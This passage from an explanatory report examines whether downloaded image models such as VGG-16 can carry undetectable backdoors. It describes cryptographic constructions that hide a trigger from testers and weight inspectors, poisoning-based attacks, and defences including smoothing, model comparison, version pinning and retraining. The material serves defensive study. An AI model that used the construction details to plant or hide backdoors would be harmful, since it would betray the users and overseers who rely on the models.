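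No efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored and original networks differ. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The backdoor is also harder to copy than a yellow square, which anyone can use after seeing it. Seeing many signed photographs does not help anyone to sign another.

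A user who can read the weights can see the signature check, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide. To fool such a user, they needed a different construction, which covers a much narrower class of networks.

These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights of the output layer. In the main version, the network computes

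h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

where g_i and b_i are the random numbers of hidden neuron i, ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the products of g_i and x, and w_i is a trained weight. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. They look random, but each g_i has a hidden relationship to the secret key k, so that ⟨g_i, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an image therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign. The label flips.

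To detect this backdoor, a program would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from honest ones, which is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on those problems to protect data against quantum computers. The proof holds even if the user has all the weights and training data. Under a different hardness assumption, a similar construction works for one-hidden-layer networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero, as VGG's do. The backdoor in the cosine version is easy to copy because anyone can find the key by comparing one altered image with its original.

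### Whether the proof covers a downloaded VGG

If a company ran a VGG-16 on its own servers and let customers send it photographs, the signature construction would apply, and customers could not find the backdoor by testing the model. A downloaded VGG-16 is different because the user has the weights and often builds the layers from torchvision's code, which contains no signature check.

An attacker might try to build the signature check out of VGG-16's existing neurons. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a network only a few layers deep can verify some signatures, so a large network could have room for the check. They do not prove that someone examining the weights would miss it. The check could also fail in practice because Torchvision resizes a photograph before it reaches the network. Resizing would scramble a signature stored in the lowest bits of the pixel values, unless the attacker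 controlled the resized image. Error-correcting codes can make a signature more robust, but they require larger changes to the picture.

The construction that hides a backdoor from a user who has the weights does not cover VGG-16, because training changes the weights in all 16 of its layers. An attacker could plant a pattern in the random starting weights, but the proof does not show that it would survive training. The 2022 paper lists such a backdoor as an open problem.

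The proof therefore rules out a detector that works on every classifier, but not one that works on every VGG-16. VGG users still have reason for concern, because GRASP and larger triggers already evade existing detectors without cryptography.

The paper also shows that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves every weight unchanged. A signature backdoor could therefore survive any amount of retraining. A user who retrained the whole network would notice that it learned nothing, but a user who froze its layers and trained a new layer on top might not.

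### Replies to the proof

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko reasons that if ordinary training can teach a network to recognise a trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same training to produce a network that recognises it too. If the trigger is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail. A secret key makes no difference, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

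This means that a defender with as many labelled examples as OpenVisionLab's contractor had could reconstruct the rule that triggers the yellow-square backdoor. Someone who has just downloaded the network has no triggered examples, and Kaneko's result does not provide a way to get them. The result also does not defeat the 2022 constructions, which work through the random numbers or the structure of the network. Kaneko's experiments were on language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.

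A different reply accepts that some backdoors are undetectable and tries to remove them anyway. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They illustrate the method with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

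P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

With n = 100, x = 27, y = 45 and u = 60, the inner steps give 87 and 85, which add up to 172, or 72 modulo 100, the right answer. The user never runs P on 27 + 45, so an attacker who has corrupted that one sum gains nothing. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same approach works on a classifier if the correct answers for different inputs are related in a known way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it removes backdoors when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or what they call a Fourier-heavy function, a group that includes shallow decision trees. The method requires only queries to the model and no assumptions about how the attacker built it. But there is no known rule for working out a photograph's label from the labels of random others, so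 these proofs offer a VGG user no protection yet.

Adding noise is easier to try on images. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest evaluating several noisy copies of each input and averaging the answers, which neutralises a backdoor if the attacker's change to the image is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. A yellow square that covers hundreds of pixels would still trigger a backdoor despite a little noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reject the method as a defence against backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the images near a chosen one.

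In a 2024 study, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues model backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses both the correct function and the backdoor, and the defender must recover the right answer on a random input. Defence in this game is possible for some classes of function and impossible for others.

A publisher could instead prove that the training was honest. The proof would have to cover how the random numbers were chosen, because in the cosine construction an attacker who chooses them can plant a backdoor even if the training record lists every photograph, line of code and setting correctly. To prevent this, the user could supply the numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together. Either would have to happen before training starts, so neither can help with a VGG-16 that is already in the zoo.

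## Why users trust downloaded models and how they can rely on them less

No search can show that a downloaded VGG-16 is free of backdoors, so anyone who uses one accepts some risk. Some users accept it because they trust the publisher not to have tampered with the file or let anyone else do so. Others have doubts but use the model anyway because they cannot train one themselves. Users with doubts will probably take an easy precaution when one is available, while those who trust the publisher may see no need for it.

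Researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) doubted the reliability of public language model rankings but still consulted them when choosing a model. One researcher trusted colleagues most, then outside testers, and a model's maker least. Some settled for a model that was good enough instead of looking for the best.

### Interviews with twelve contributors

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, asked 12 people how they choose models. The researchers contacted the 50 paying and 50 non-paying Hugging Face users who had uploaded the most models. Nine of the 12 participants had paid accounts. Eleven worked with text models and six with image models.

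The 12 users described a similar routine. They first decide whether an existing model could do the job, then pick an architecture and look for a trained version of it. They download a few candidates, retrain them on their own data and compare the results. All of them preferred model hubs to GitHub projects, mainly because hub models are easier to use.

Most considered a model's popularity, which they took as a sign that other people trust it. They often chose models from large technology companies such as Google and Meta because the training data was carefully cleaned and the models were easy to retrain. These are reasons to expect a good model, but they are little evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Three people said they reuse models because they lack the computing power to train their own, which reflects a lack of alternatives more than trust.

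Ten of the 12 complained of missing information. They wanted to know how publishers had prepared the training data, what the training logs showed and what the licence allowed. Nine had found that models did not perform as claimed. Two said they sometimes could not reproduce a publisher's results, even when they followed the same steps with the same data and hardware.

Only three mentioned security or privacy. One would not send sensitive data to Hugging Face's servers for processing. Another worried about models trained with malicious intent, and a third pointed out that without training logs it is hard to know what produced a model.

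Twelve interviews can show that a practice exists and why some people follow it, but not how common it is. Even if the 12 interviewees had been a random sample, three mentions of security would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 57%. The interviewees were also unusually active contributors, and probably knew more about models than most people who download them. The researchers heard nothing substantially new after the seventh interview, which suggests that they covered this group's main concerns. They report a response rate of 24%, but 12 out of 100 is 12%.

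People may also worry about security without bringing it up. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, which let people pick their concerns from a list, 28 of 53 respondents feared that a PyTorch model might run harmful code when weights-only loading was off, and 13 feared this when it was on. Respondents were not told beforehand that the survey focused on security, so they had less reason to exaggerate their concern. Of the 53, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans uploads. This sample is small too, and came partly from social media.

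### How flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar studied what developers do rather than what they say. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. They also traced the models through software packages, retrained models and Hugging Face Spaces.

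| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Where they ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Starting points for retraining | 136 | 419 new models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

One flagged text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and other people had retrained it into 24 new models. Only four of those 24 had moved to safetensors.

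The paper calls all the flagged models "vulnerable", but a flag shows only that a scanner found a risky feature. The model that appeared most often was a small test file from Hugging Face itself. The most frequently retrained model was YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. A program may also name a model without ever loading it.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of loading these models. None of the patterns they found included a check of a hash or signature. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but the method kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could have missed checks that a few developers wrote.

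They also counted 533 places where code loaded a flagged pickle file without protection. In 261 of these, the developer had disabled an available safeguard or had not enabled it. Some of the 261 would be safe with a current version of PyTorch, which turns on weights-only loading by default.

### The argument from reputation and popularity

Users often conclude that a downloaded model is safe because its publisher is reputable, many others use it without complaint, and it performs well.

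A publisher with a good reputation is less likely to cause harm deliberately, because it has more to lose. It is also more likely to fix mistakes, as PyTorch did when it corrected its EfficientNet file names within days. But reputation is a good reason to trust a file only if the file came from that publisher and nobody else could alter it. A verified badge on Hugging Face confirms an organisation's identity, but Siddiq and colleagues note that it does not mean anyone has audited the organisation's models. Jiang and colleagues found that any member with permission to edit could change every model the organisation owned, so an attacker who stole one such member's password could do the same.

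Attackers have also reached users through well-known software from reputable developers. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on YOLO in which altered code ran a cryptocurrency miner before loading a model.

Download counts are hard to interpret because they include automatic downloads by programs and can be inflated, as probably happened with the fake Privacy Filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning From the Best* that popular models had longer descriptions and more code examples. From these and other features, such as file size, they could predict which models had many downloads with an AUC of 0.861. This does not prove that a long description makes a model popular, but an attacker can easily write one.

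Most models have few users who could complain. After Wu and colleagues excluded recent and small repositories, 967,002 models remained, and only about 7% of those had two or more likes.

Even a large number of users will report only what they can notice. If each of n users independently has a chance p of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has 10,000 users and one in 1,000 would notice a fault, the chance that at least one of them notices is above 99.99%. A popular model that mislabels ordinary photographs is therefore unlikely to escape attention for long. Users can't notice a backdoor unless they happen to use the trigger, so each user's chance of noticing is close to zero and more users make little difference. Users who do notice a fault may also not report it. The wrong hash for Network in Network drew no public complaint.

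Claims about a model's performance also need checking. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most-downloaded Hugging Face models for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between the models' rankings by downloads and by test score ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the test, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They also report that about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance.

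In one of the study's examples, a model that ranked 12th by downloads came 266th on a collection of tweets. This is weaker evidence against relying on popularity than it seems, because the model's developers built it for German and the tweets are in English. Popularity may be a better guide among models meant for the same task and language. The study also covers only text models.

This premise is the easiest to establish, because users can measure accuracy directly. It is also the least relevant to safety, since the backdoored networks that Gu and colleagues built performed well on ordinary images. The three premises together are decent evidence that a model will work but weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

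### The case for accepting the risk

Users still have a reasonable case for skipping the checks. MalHug, the search described earlier, identified about one model in 7,800 as malicious. If a thorough check takes an hour, someone checking models at random would need about four years of full-time work to find a malicious one. The malspark scan found a far lower rate, although it looked for different attacks.

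The share of flagged models is higher, at about one in 157. This compares the 16,977 models in the October study with the 2,669,509 public repositories that Hugging Face had in February 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. Most of the flags are warnings about a format or feature, so a user who investigated each one would spend much of the time on harmless files.

Avoiding risky features can also create extra work. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers copied repositories and edited the files by hand to avoid running a publisher's code, and then had to maintain their own versions.

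These arguments are strongest for slow checks on well-known files. A person's risk depends on which models they choose, and torchvision's VGG-16 is safer than a stranger's recent upload. Some precautions, such as choosing a safetensors copy, take only a minute, and the low rate of attacks is no reason to skip them.

### What years without a report are worth

Another reason to trust the old image networks is that people have used them for years, and nobody seems to have reported a backdoor in the standard files. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to find one.

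Let p be the chance that a file has a backdoor, judged before considering its history, and d the chance that someone would have found and reported a backdoor by now. If nobody has reported one, and false reports are rare enough to ignore, the chance becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is one in 1,000. If people had searched so well that d was 90%, years without a reported problem would lower the chance to about one in 10,000. If d was only 1%, the chance would barely fall, to about one in 1,010.

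The chance of detection, d, is probably high for malicious code in a popular pickle file, because scanners and curious programmers can read the instructions. It is probably low for a backdoor in the weights. Many researchers have worked with these networks, but they often treated them as clean starting points. Jin and colleagues, for instance, added their own backdoor to PyTorch's ResNet-50 weights.

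A better reason to trust the oldest files is their age. Simonyan and Zisserman released Oxford's VGG weights about three years before Gu and colleagues described their attack. Few people then would have thought of planting a backdoor in them or had a reason to do it. This lowers p, whatever d is.

The history belongs to one particular file, however. A new upload named VGG-16 shares it only if the weights match the old ones.

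### Fixing the version and limiting the damage

No method of removing backdoors is certain to work, so practical measures reduce how much a user has to trust or how much harm a bad file can do. In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on these measures with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The advice is mainly for governments and large organisations. The agencies recommend using reputable sources but still treating everything from the web as untrusted.

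Pinning a model means always requesting one exact version of it, which Hugging Face identifies by its commit. Pinning would have protected anyone who pinned the two malspark models before the attacker added the malicious commands. It does not help if the chosen version was already bad, and users who pin a faulty model will also miss the correction.

Hugging Face advises users to read a repository's code and preview its files before downloading, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Its software does not enforce this advice.

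A pinned version can still disappear if its publisher deletes it. An organisation that keeps an internal copy still has the version and can control who may change it. The Australian guidance recommends a registry of versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, with new tests before each update. For VGG-16, the registry could hold the weights, the label list and the image settings, with a record of where each came from. The organisation should store the hashes separately from the files.

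Users can limit what harmful code can do by running the model in an isolated environment with no internet connection and no access to private files. The environment takes in photographs and returns only scores. Code hidden in a pickle file would have no passwords to steal and no easy way to send anything out. A backdoor in the weights would still work, because its only effect is a wrong score.

The agencies revised their advice in March 2026. The additions include testing whether models perform as expected, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). These tests can reveal a damaged model or a gradual loss of accuracy, but they are unlikely to expose a backdoor.

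### Comparing independently trained models

A user can run several models on the same photograph and compare their labels. If one of three networks has the yellow-square backdoor, it will label a marked stop sign as a goldfish, but the other two will outvote it whenever they agree with each other. They would agree most of the time, since the separately trained ResNet-50 networks described earlier agreed on about 85% of ordinary images. An attacker would have to put the same backdoor in two of the networks to win the vote reliably.

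A user with only two networks can send a photograph to a person for review when the networks disagree. At ResNet-50's rate, the person would have to check about 150 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs. A narrower task may need far less checking, because two networks that are each 98% accurate can disagree on at most 4% of images.

The networks being compared must come from separate training runs. PyTorch's VGG-16 would be a suitable comparison for Oxford's, but the Keras copy would not, because it contains Oxford's weights. Poisoned photographs in ImageNet could still affect all three, because they were all trained on it.

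The Australian guidance includes this method, but warns that the extra work may not be practical where the risk is low.

### Retraining from scratch

A user who trains a network from random starting weights does not need to trust anyone else's weights. This now takes a modest amount of computation. Processing one image with ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion multiply-and-add steps, and training on it takes roughly three times as many because training also involves working out how to change each weight. Going through 1.2 million photographs 90 times therefore takes about 1.3 × 10^18 steps.

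A data-centre GPU that sustains 30 trillion of these steps a second would finish in about 12 hours. Renting it at $2 to $3 an hour would cost between $25 and $37. VGG-16 needs nearly four times as much computation per image, so it would take about two days and cost $90 to $140. These estimates are based on an assumed speed and price, and leave out storage, failed attempts and the engineer's time, which may well cost more than the GPU.

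A user who retrains a model has to trust the dataset and the training software instead. If someone had added doctored photographs to the user's copy of ImageNet, the user would train the backdoor into the model without knowing it. Looking at each of the 1.2 million photographs for one second would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, and a reviewer could still miss a small sticker.

Checking the dataset's hash is a sensible start, but Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face's library for loading datasets makes only basic checks by default and does not verify the hashes of downloaded files. The Australian guidance recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system and scanning it before use.

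The same guidance suggests "reproducible builds", in which developers release a model's components and instructions so that users can build it themselves and check that the hashes match. For a network trained on GPUs, the hashes would probably differ even if nobody had tampered with the model, but users would still have a model they had trained themselves.

### A student and a maker of medical devices

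A student might want to use VGG-16 to sort holiday photographs, while a company might want to use it to help doctors assess pictures of skin.

| Measure | Student | Device maker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | note the library version and the weights used | pin every file and approve each change |
| Internal copy | keep the file with the project | keep a controlled registry with separate hashes |
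| Isolation | use it for files from strangers | use it for testing and in the finished product |
| Comparing models | unnecessary | worthwhile if a wrong answer could harm a patient |
| Retraining from scratch | unnecessary | worth considering, with a checked dataset |

The main danger to the student is malicious code, since few people would gain from making the model misclassify holiday photographs. Using weights from torchvision itself, with the hash check and weights-only loading turned on, removes most of that danger and takes a few minutes. The student could run a model from an unknown account in an online notebook that holds no private files. Training a network on ImageNet would probably take more effort than the project justifies.

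The device maker has more reason to worry about the weights, because a wrong label could delay treatment. Retraining would cost little compared with developing and testing the device. It would also give the company its own record of the data, settings and software used in training, which it could not get by downloading VGG-16.

Regulators may ask for some of that record. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for medical devices that use AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FDA asks makers to explain any pre-trained models they used, including the training datasets and how they obtained the models, but the draft does not explicitly address open-source or third-party models.

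The FDA also recommends that a device's labelling describe the sources of the development data and the sample size. It asks for performance figures with confidence intervals and separate results for important groups of patients, clinical sites and imaging equipment. Separate results could expose a side effect of tampering that an overall score hides, as in the road-sign network with the bomb trigger, but not a backdoor that leaves every group's results unchanged.

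The recommendations are not binding, and *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in July 2026. A company that trained its own network could answer the questions about pre-trained models from its own records. One that used the VGG-16 from Keras could name ImageNet and Oxford, but would have to rely on Oxford's account of the training.
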